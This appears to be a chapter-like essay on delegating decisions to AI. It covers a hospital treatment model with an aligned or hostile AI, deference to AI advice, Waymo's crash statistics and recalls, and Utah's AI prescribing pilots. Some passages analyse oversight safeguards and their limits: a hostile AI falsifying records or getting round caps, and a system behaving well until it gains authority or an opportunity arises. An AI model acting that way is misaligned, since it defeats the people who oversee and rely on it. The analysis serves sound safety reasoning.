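*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers a principal who, unlike Alice, cannot put odds on the adviser's private interests. In its main example, a hospital decides which patients should receive a risky treatment. Treatment counts as 1 if it benefits the patient and −1 if it harms them, and no treatment counts as 0. The hospital knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. An AI system can use further data, such as medical images and notes, to choose whom to treat. The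 AI is either aligned with the hospital or trying to make things as bad as possible.

In a group where treatment helps 70% of patients and harms the other 30%, the hospital without the AI treats everyone and gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per patient. With the AI, it fixes the share treated at 70% and lets the AI choose whom to treat. In the best case, the data reveal exactly who benefits and the AI treats all of them, which gives 0.7. In the worst case, the data are just as revealing but the AI is hostile. It treats all of the 30% who are harmed and another 40% who benefit, which gives 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

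The AI therefore adds 0.3 at best and takes away 0.3 at worst. The gain and loss are equal because the AI can only choose which 30% go untreated. An aligned AI leaves untreated the people who would each have lost 1, and a hostile AI leaves untreated people who would each have gained 1. For any success rate p above one half, the payoffs are 2p − 1 without the AI, p with an aligned AI and 3p − 2 with a hostile one, so the gain and the loss are both 1 − p. In groups where treatment helps fewer than half, the hospital would otherwise treat nobody, and the gain and the loss are both p. On a plot of best-case payoff against worst-case payoff, the hospital's efficient choices lie on a straight line with a slope of −1.

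Fudenberg and Liang assume that the hospital judges each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. If the best case gets weight w, relying on the AI is worth 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w), which is more than 0.4 only if w is more than one half. Partial reliance does not improve the trade-off, because it reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion.

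The weight expresses the hospital's caution, not a probability, but the formula L / (G + L) gives the same threshold of one half because G and L are equal. In the box example, the threshold was one in five. Bob's private interests sometimes conflicted with what Alice wanted, but he was not trying to hurt her, so she lost much less from a misaligned Bob than she would have gained from an aligned one.

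### Limiting what a hostile delegate can do

The fixed treatment rate is itself a safeguard. A hostile AI that could choose how many people to treat would treat only the 30% whom the treatment harms, for a payoff of −0.3. Fixing the rate at 70% raises the worst-case payoff to 0.1 without lowering the best-case payoff, since an aligned AI with perfect data would treat 70% anyway.

The hospital can enforce the rate without understanding the AI, because it can count how many patients the AI treated even if it never learns whether the AI was right about a particular patient. In the later version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang compare this with the oversight of lenders, where regulators treat unusual approval or denial rates as a reason to look more closely. The AI systems that prescribe medicines in Utah also have capped authority, though the cap is on what they may prescribe.

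The other safeguard is to restrict the data that the AI can use. Suppose the hospital supplies only data that can never put a patient's chance of benefiting above 80%, though they may show that a patient has no chance. At best, the data identify 12.5% of the group as certain not to benefit, and everyone else has an 80% chance. An aligned AI leaves out those 12.5%, which raises the payoff from 0.4 to 0.525. A hostile AI cannot identify anyone who is certain to benefit, so the most harm it can do is to leave out 12.5% who each have an 80% chance. Each of them loses 0.6 on average, which lowers the payoff to 0.325.

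The AI now adds 0.125 at best and takes away 0.075 at worst, so delegation is worthwhile once the best case has more than three eighths of the weight. The hospital has given up most of the possible gain in exchange for a better ratio of gain to loss. The restriction is one-sided because of what the hospital would do without the AI. If it would otherwise treat everyone, an aligned AI helps by finding people to leave out, so evidence that treatment will fail is useful and evidence that it will succeed is dangerous. If it would otherwise treat nobody, the reverse is true.

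The model also implies that a cautious hospital should use the AI first for patients whose odds of benefiting from treatment are closest to even. The hospital's own knowledge is least useful for these patients, so it has least to lose by letting something else choose. In an example with three age groups, treatment helps 52% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75, and 10% of those over 75. With the best choice of data for each group, some reliance on the AI is worthwhile until the hospital gives the worst case about 96% of the weight for the youngest group, 71% for the middle group and 56% for the oldest.

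### How far the assumptions hold

Both models depend on the principal knowing the payoffs, and the threshold of one half depends on treating a harm as exactly as bad as a benefit is good. If harm counted twice as much, a hospital would still treat everyone in the 70% group, for a payoff of 0.1. An aligned AI would now raise that payoff by 0.6 by sparing the people who would be harmed, while a hostile one would still lower it by only 0.3, so a weight of one third on the best case would be enough to justify delegating. In a group where treatment helps 30%, the hospital would treat nobody. A hostile AI could then lower the payoff by 0.6 by treating the wrong people, while an aligned one could raise it by only 0.3, so the best case would need a weight of two thirds. A hospital has to know how it values different mistakes before it can say how much trust an AI needs, and MYCIN's experts could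 not state those values precisely.

Fudenberg and Liang's best and worst cases both assume that the extra data are highly informative. If the data were useless, even an aligned AI would have to fill its 70% quota at random. The payoff would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which is worse than treating everyone. A principal who worries only about hostile aims can overlook the more ordinary risk that an aligned system lacks useful information.

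A wholly hostile delegate is also an extreme assumption. Fudenberg and Liang note that a misaligned AI need not be malicious, since it may have learned to pursue a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Such a system would choose some of the wrong patients but rarely the worst possible set, so the true loss would usually be smaller than the loss in the model. But the model is too optimistic about what a hostile AI could do. In the model, the AI can only choose badly among the patients it is given. It cannot falsify records, get round the cap or persuade the hospital to raise it. The worst-case calculation is therefore only as reliable as the hospital's knowledge of what the AI can do.

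The limit on data raises a similar difficulty, because the hospital must be confident that no combination of the inputs reveals more than it intended. A very capable system may find patterns that nobody knew were there, so the hospital's judgement about what the system can infer becomes less reliable as the system's ability grows, unlike a count of treated patients. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such limits from real data.

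Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected payoff according to stable beliefs and aims. They concede that AI systems built from neural networks may not do this, because the systems' preferences can be inconsistent or change with context. But they argue that if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when both parties are rational and easy to interpret, it can only be harder with opaque systems. This is a reasonable defence of their negative result about universal delegation, but it gives less support to their positive result about delegating one kind of decision. Such limited delegation is safe only if the system behaves predictably on those decisions, and a system whose aims change with context might not.

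Their model also requires probabilities for the delegate's possible aims. A principal who lacks them could try to learn by delegating some decisions and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which this usually led to the right policy, but they recommend it mainly for repeated, low-stakes decisions. The method would fail if the delegate behaved well only until it had more authority.

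Another approach does without probabilities. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who wants to minimise her largest possible regret, which is the most her policy could fall short of the best choice in any situation. The best rule lets the delegate take a default action or choose from a limited range of alternatives that differ substantially from it. The principal sets the boundaries partly at random, which spreads her risk across situations. She can therefore still benefit from the delegate's knowledge when she can't assign probabilities, but her ignorance is a reason to shape its discretion.

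### Should an AI's verdict replace a person's own reasons?

Someone who keeps the decision can still consult an AI, but must then decide how to use its judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether the judgement of a recognised authority should replace a person's own reasons or be weighed alongside them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines this dispute for AI systems that reliably outperform people in some field.

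The argument for replacement appeals to track records. Suppose a system gets 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses right and a doctor gets 70% right, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 27 of those. A doctor who sometimes goes with her own opinion, and can't tell when she should, will do worse than one who always follows the system. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski have made this kind of argument about authorities in general.

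Lange replies with three objections that apply to human authorities and, in Lange's view, even more to AI. An authority may have missed something that the person deferring to it knows, and an AI's success can lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons. People can also become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities, and an AI may show none of the hesitation or inconsistency that reveals a bad expert. Finally, a person who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output has no reasons left. This last objection is weaker against chatbots, which will give reasons on request, although those may not be the reasons that produced the verdict.

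Lange proposes instead that people treat the AI's verdict as a weighty reason and combine it with their own reasons. On this view, they should defer by default, except when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or when they have a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

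In ordinary cases, then, the doctor should do the same thing on both views. The views differ over the exceptions, and the track-record argument is little help with those because it assumes that the doctor cannot tell which disagreements are special. The last of Lange's four conditions is the difficult one, because a doctor who counts every hunch as something the system failed to consider will overrule a better judge more or less at random.

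Decision theory supports weighing an adviser's advice rather than simply following it, at least for someone who knows how the adviser tends to err. The essay *local trust* describes a listener who is right to trust a forecaster over her own unaided judgement about rain. When the forecaster says 75%, the listener's best estimate is 70%, because she knows the forecaster is slightly overconfident at that level. Letting the forecaster decide is better than ignoring the forecast, but it is better still for her to correct the forecast for this overconfidence and then decide for herself.

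The difference between letting an adviser decide and using its advice as evidence is larger for the adviser who never put the chance of disease below 40%. Letting it decide lost 100 for every 100 patients. But if a doctor has learned from past cases that its "40%" always means the patient is healthy, she can treat only the patients it is certain have the disease, and gain 140.

A person who doesn't know how an AI adviser errs, or whether it is honest, can limit how much its reports change her beliefs. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) analyse an adviser who reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. To do as well as possible in the worst case, the listener adopts the adviser's stated beliefs when they fall within a "trust region" and treats anything more extreme as if it were at the region's nearest edge. If the region ran from 20% to 80%, for instance, she would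 accept a report of 70% but treat a report of 95% as 80%.

Weighing takes time, and a principal usually delegates because she has too little of it. A hospital that makes thousands of decisions a day cannot have a doctor reconsider each one. It can turn most of Lange's conditions into standing rules, so that the system does not handle cases outside its field, stops when its errors rise, and passes a case to a doctor when a second system gives a different answer. But no rule can cover the reasons the system leaves out, because nobody can list them in advance, so someone who knows the patient still has to look at the case to catch them.

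## Driverless cars: trust from a track record

A passenger in a driverless taxi usually can't weigh the car's judgement against her own, because the car has braked or turned before she has formed a view. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The software decides how fast to go, when to change lanes and when to stop. Staff at a remote centre respond when the software requests help, but they only give advice.

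The software relies heavily on trained neural networks, so engineers can correct particular faults but cannot show that none remain. A strict reading of the verification condition would have kept the cars off public roads. It would also rule out human drivers, who get a licence by passing one short test. But people can count the crashes of both kinds of driver and use statistics to judge how much those counts prove.

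### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. If that chance is under 5%, a clean run would be a surprise, and a statistician can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The boundary lies where e<sup>−np</sup> = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np = 3 and

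p = 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which puts the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure. The rule is slightly too pessimistic for very small samples. MYCIN covered every treatable infection in ten meningitis cases, which under the exact formula is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the central calculation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Average drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance, so a car that drove it without a death would probably be no worse than they are. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years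 to cover the distance.

Even then, the developer would have shown only that the car was no more deadly than the average driver, provided nobody had died. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Some claims Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles to establish. They concluded that test driving alone could not show a car to be safe before its release.

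The distance is so long because deaths are rare. Less serious failures happen more often, so a developer can learn about them much sooner. The first two rates below are those Waymo uses for human drivers in its cities, and the last is the usual target for passenger aircraft.

| Failure | Rate to beat | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million miles |
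| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
| Death on the road | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A company can start with a few driverless cars, count minor injuries, and expand if the count is low. A track record can't exist until someone lets the cars drive, so the company builds one by delegating a little at a time. But inferring a low death rate from a low injury rate assumes that a machine with few minor crashes also has few fatal ones. This may not hold, because a machine might fail in a different pattern from people.

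### Why aircraft makers cannot rely on counting

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of testing on a single machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single machine would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

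Butler and Finelli also asked whether a tester could save time by fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as the programmers removed bugs. They fitted a trend to this program and five others, and calculated how many more bugs programmers would have to remove to reach the target. Finding the last of those bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, because it would cause failures so rarely. These estimates also assume that the trend continues far beyond anything anyone has observed.

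Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini had argued in 1993 that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running the next thousand without failure.

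Counting deaths per mile can show whether a driverless car is as safe as a human driver because people accept much more risk on the road than in the air. At 30 miles an hour, one death per 92 million miles is one per three million hours, roughly 300 times the rate that aviation allows for catastrophic failures. Counting could never show that a car meets the aviation standard. That would take evidence about how the system works and how its makers built it.

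### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The cars had about 183 crashes with an injury where human drivers would have had 1,024 (82% fewer), and 3 with a serious injury or a death where human drivers would have had 58 (95% fewer).

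The 95% reduction in serious crashes is less precise than it looks, because it is based on only three crashes. If crashes occur at random with a steady average rate, three observed crashes are compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction. For all injury crashes, the same calculation gives about 79% to 85%.

The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction in both. In Los Angeles the cars had driven 67 million miles, so the rule of three puts their rate below 0.045 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they had driven only 8.6 million miles, so by the same rule their rate could be as high as 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22.

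Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. These are the main types that injured someone:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
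| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Follow-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The smallest gain is in front-to-rear crashes. These include cases where another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which better software can only partly prevent. Waymo does not publish who was at fault.

Waymo compiles these figures about its own product, and its researchers led the journal papers that set out the method. Outsiders can check the figures to some extent, because federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes and the company publishes the data others need to repeat the analysis. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study of insurance claims with Waymo, and a later study of this kind, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

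Several choices in the method could make the cars look safer than they are. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that correction, its advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, though human crash rates are higher late at night. And a car with no driver has one fewer person in it to injure. But the cars also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is sitting behind it. None of these factors comes close to explaining the whole gap.

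The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo includes them in its serious crashes but does not report them separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. At the national average, its mileage would have produced about three deaths. That mileage is now very near the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but the calculation applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. A count that ignores fault has to include that crash. It is plausible that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, given how few serious crashes they have, but their mileage has not yet established it.

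### Which human driver?

Waymo compares its cars with an average for human drivers that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing some of today's driving would reduce injuries. But a sober, attentive woman choosing between a Waymo and driving herself should compare the car with her own driving.

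The cars' rate of injury crashes is 18% of the human average, so a careful driver would be safer overall only if her rate were less than about a fifth of the average. But in front-to-rear crashes the cars' rate is 52% of the average, so a driver twice as safe as average would match them.

Nobody can properly compare the crash rates of driverless cars with those of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Police record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records the drunk journeys that end safely. When Waymo tests its software on simulated collisions, it uses a model of an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict". Its closest real-world comparison is with people in recent car models, who make fewer insurance claims than drivers in general. Waymo's rate of injury claims was 90% lower than theirs and 92% lower than that of drivers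 in general.

Britain has set a standard for self-driving vehicles that is above the average human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which these vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The wording is similar to the older legal definition of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. It excludes drunk and distracted drivers but does not require exceptional skill. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government announced in June 2025 that the full scheme would not take effect until the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

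The British standard could apply to a vehicle's overall record or to its individual acts. On the first reading, a vehicle passes if it has no more crashes than careful drivers would have over the same distance. On the second, it fails whenever it does something no careful driver would do. The readings conflict for a car that rarely crashes but occasionally makes a mistake that almost any attentive person would avoid. Judging by the overall record is better for minimising injuries. But courts judge human drivers by their acts, and twenty years without an accident is no defence to a charge of running a red light.

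There is a case for not setting the safety standard too high. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Moor similarly argues that letting people override a better driver may lead to more deaths. But a slight advantage is hard to confirm. A large one shows up quickly in the data, whereas it takes a very long time to tell a car that is 5% better than people from one that is 5% worse.

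### One update, three thousand cars

RAND's calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo, however, keeps changing its software. The company pools the crashes from all its releases and argues that most of the miles are recent. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far, but it is less informative about the next release.

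No software release stays in use long enough to be trusted on its own record alone. At four million miles a week, the cars would take about sixteen months to drive 275 million miles, and the company would replace the software many times in that period. In practice, people assume that a new version keeps most of the old one's reliability. They are usually right, but the assumption depends on a judgement about what the engineers changed, which can't be made from the mileage.

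A 2025 update to Waymo's driverless cars shows how a software change can introduce a fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes what happened. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. Neither feature had caused a problem alone, but with both in place, when a car had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and drive it past the bus.

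The fault was present in all 3,067 cars that ran the software. Careless human drivers have different bad habits, and thousands of them don't pick up the same new one in the same month. The rule of three assumes that crashes and violations are independent. A shared fault breaks that assumption, so a fleet's record can quickly go from good to bad. Shared software also lets a company fix a fault quickly. Once Waymo had a correction, it installed it in every car within twelve days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

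The correction does not seem to have been enough. Waymo believed it had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the district's total as 19. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

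How reassuring that is depends on how many school buses the cars met. Waymo would need about 3,000 stops in a row without a violation, all on the corrected software, to show that the cars now fail at fewer than one stop in a thousand.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

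The incident complicates the idea that a human in the loop makes a system safe. The car had correctly stopped, and moved only because it accepted a person's mistaken answer. Whether its driving was acceptable also depends on the standard used. Waymo's cars may well meet a standard of passing school buses less often than people do, and Waymo's safety board looked at human rates of illegal passing before deciding on the recall. But the car and all five other drivers fell short of what a careful and competent driver would have done.

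None of the violations described in the recall led to a collision, so someone who looked only at the crash figures would not have known that anything had changed. The evidence of the violations came from school bus cameras, police citations and Waymo's own monitoring.

### Outside the conditions of the record

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars whose software could not recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). It had paused its freeway routes (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*), but its cars were back on freeways by the autumn. They drove into closed lanes eight more times in October and early November, and there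 were three further incidents on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Another car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic.

California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", though nobody had been hurt. Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere and issued a recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. It issued a second recall the same day because the cars did not always stay stopped when police signalled them to, a fault it had already corrected. By the end of the month, it still had no lasting repair for the problem behind the first recall.

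Nobody could have predicted any of this from the 271 million miles, just as a doctor could not have judged from MYCIN's score on meningitis how well it would handle pneumonia. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar reservation, because the data come only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how well the cars drive in it. Flooding was another gap in the record. In April 2026, according to Fox Business, an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down, and drove into it. Its software did not always bring the car to a full stop for flooding on faster roads.

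California's response fitted the evidence fairly well. It disallowed the kind of driving where the cars had a poor record and let them continue on city streets, where their record is good. A principal can do this only if she can tell the two kinds of driving apart and enforce the boundary. That is simple for freeways, which are on every map, but harder for floods and police roadblocks, which can appear anywhere.

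Some failures would be too rare to show up even on familiar streets. For example, an error in an update might make every car in the fleet misjudge the same signal within the same hour. To estimate the risk of that kind of disaster, we should count updates rather than miles, because each update could introduce such an error. If a company had released 60 updates without a disaster, we could conclude from the rule of three only that the chance of disaster was below about 5% per update. Releasing each update to a few cars first, as Waymo did with its school-bus correction, limits the damage from faults that appear immediately, but it does little against faults that appear only on an unusual day.

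A record can also mislead because someone intends it to. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test, so the official results understated what the cars emitted on the road. Waymo's crash figures are harder to fake because they come from ordinary journeys, and there is no sign that its cars pursue any aim of their own. But a system with such an aim might behave well on every ordinary journey and badly only when a particular opportunity arose. Until then the number of relevant trials would be zero, however many miles it had driven, and 3/n sets no limit when n is zero. To find out what such a system would do, people would have to examine its workings or stage the opportunity so convincingly that it could not tell the difference.

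## AI systems that prescribe medicines in Utah

Utah's contracts with companies whose AI systems prescribe medicines follow the same approach as a gradual rollout of driverless cars, in which a company starts with a few cars and adds more while crash counts stay low. Doctronic's system, which went live in January 2026, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, most of them for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. In October the state approved a system from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions for acne. The Utah Department of Commerce says another pilot automates renewals of mental health medicines.

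A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend certain rules for one company, so that officials can gather evidence before any permanent change to the law. The Doctronic and Nolla contracts each run for twelve months, and in both the state says it does not endorse the product. The patient is the principal, and would otherwise delegate to a doctor. Utah decides only whether patients may delegate to the AI system instead.

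### From request to prescription

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Utah's contract with Doctronic, includes the company's account of how a prescription renewal works. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and the dose and compares them with Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies, other medicines or new health problems. It then applies medical guidelines and either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

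The AI cannot start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued a renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Unlike MYCIN, Doctronic's system is meant to eventually act without a doctor, but only for drugs on a list that any pharmacist can check.

Nolla's AI has a harder job in one respect, because a first prescription requires it to work out what is wrong, whereas a renewal starts from a doctor's diagnosis. But its choice of treatment is much narrower, limited to a short list of medicines that patients apply to the skin.

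### What each stage can show

Both pilots hand over authority in three stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the stages in Nolla's pilot. The last column of the table applies the rule of three (3/n) to the cases reviewed so far.

| Pilot | Patients | What a doctor does | Error rate still possible after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | 3% |
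| Nolla | 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| Nolla | 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |
| Doctronic | 1 to 250 | Approves each renewal before it goes out | 1.2% |
| Doctronic | 251 to 1,250 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.24% |
| Doctronic | 1,251 onwards | Checks 5% to 10% each month | Depends on the sample |

In the first stage, patients delegate nothing to the AI as long as the doctor judges each prescription on its merits. Delegation begins in the second stage, when a patient may pick up the medicine before a doctor looks at the file. In the third stage, most patients get a prescription that no doctor reads.

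The percentages understate the possible error rate because they include only the errors that reviewers notice. If reviewers catch half of the AI's errors, finding none in 100 patients is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%, and finding none in 500 with a rate of up to 1.2%. In general, the limit is 3/(nd), where n is the number of patients and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers also see only the decision, not what happens to the patient, so a side effect that takes two months to appear may come after the case has been recorded as a success.

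The second stage of the Doctronic pilot may also be weaker than the contract implies. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases. If so, only about 100 cases would be reviewed for every thousand patients, and even if reviewers found no errors in either stage, the true error rate could still be up to 0.9%.

Sampling in the third stage is mainly useful for detecting changes, and it can be slow. Suppose an AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 20 of them, and a software update starts causing an error in one prescription in 50. The doctor has about a one in three chance of seeing an error in the first week. It would take seven or eight weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

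Doctronic's proposal lists what the company will measure at each stage, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often doctors agree with it. But it gives no figure that the AI must reach before moving to the next stage. Officials therefore have to decide what results are good enough after seeing them, while the company is waiting to expand.

### Why thin evidence can be enough for acne

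If Nolla's AI makes no errors with its first 100 patients, its error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 12 errors among the 400 patients in the second stage. In the Doctronic pilot, the rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 250 cases without an error, which would also mean 12 errors among the 1,000 cases in the second stage.

Some mistakes are worse than others. A poor choice of acne cream will usually cause irritated skin or waste a few weeks of treatment. The patient can see the problem and stop, and the doctor who reviews the file can suggest something else. It is reasonable to accept twelve such mistakes to learn whether the system works. A mistake with acne cream could be more serious if, for example, the rash is not acne, or the patient is pregnant and the list includes a cream that doctors avoid in pregnancy. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a bleed in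 the brain, which cannot be undone.

A narrow list of drugs also makes each case more informative, because the next patient is more likely to resemble earlier ones. Nolla's AI prescribes only a handful of creams, so a hundred acne patients are a fair sample of the cases it will handle. Doctronic's first 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and since some drugs are prescribed far more often than others, many will probably have had no patients. If the AI made no mistakes with those 250, that would mostly be evidence about blood pressure pills and antidepressants.

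The safety of the Doctronic pilot depends heavily on the choice of drugs, which people made on medical grounds before there was any record of how the AI performed. Several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list before launch and had some drugs removed, but it still included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. In May 2026, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide. It also proposed that the AI ask everyone taking any of three drugs that reduce clotting about signs of bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations, and send the case to a doctor after any "yes".

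The list was supposed to leave out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the officials now proposed that patients on those three drugs, and on the blood pressure pill chlorthalidone, should have recent test results on file. They recognized this need because they knew what the drugs do, and could not have learned of it from a few hundred trouble-free renewals.

### The first results, and the doctor they are compared with

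Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Expert reviewers judged the AI's diagnosis better in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed. These results are good, but the study tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Its patients had new complaints, and the difficult part of a renewal is noticing that an old treatment no longer suits the patient.

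In May, the state published results from the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the file. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case on, doctors agreed 69% of the time and thought it was too cautious the other 31%.

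For every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72, and the first doctor had doubts about six or seven of these. About two still had no doctor's support after the second review. The AI also referred eight or nine requests that a doctor would have renewed. This is a sensible balance of errors for a new system, since an unnecessary referral causes a delay. But Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If it did, part of the system's record would have to be established again.

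The 97% figure is generous because a case passes if either doctor approves it, so adding reviewers can only raise the score. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this step couldn't catch any that the first had wrongly approved. MYCIN's evaluators found that two experts often disagree about a prescription, so some of the gap between 91% and 97% is probably due to ordinary disagreement. But the doctors who reviewed these renewals all worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

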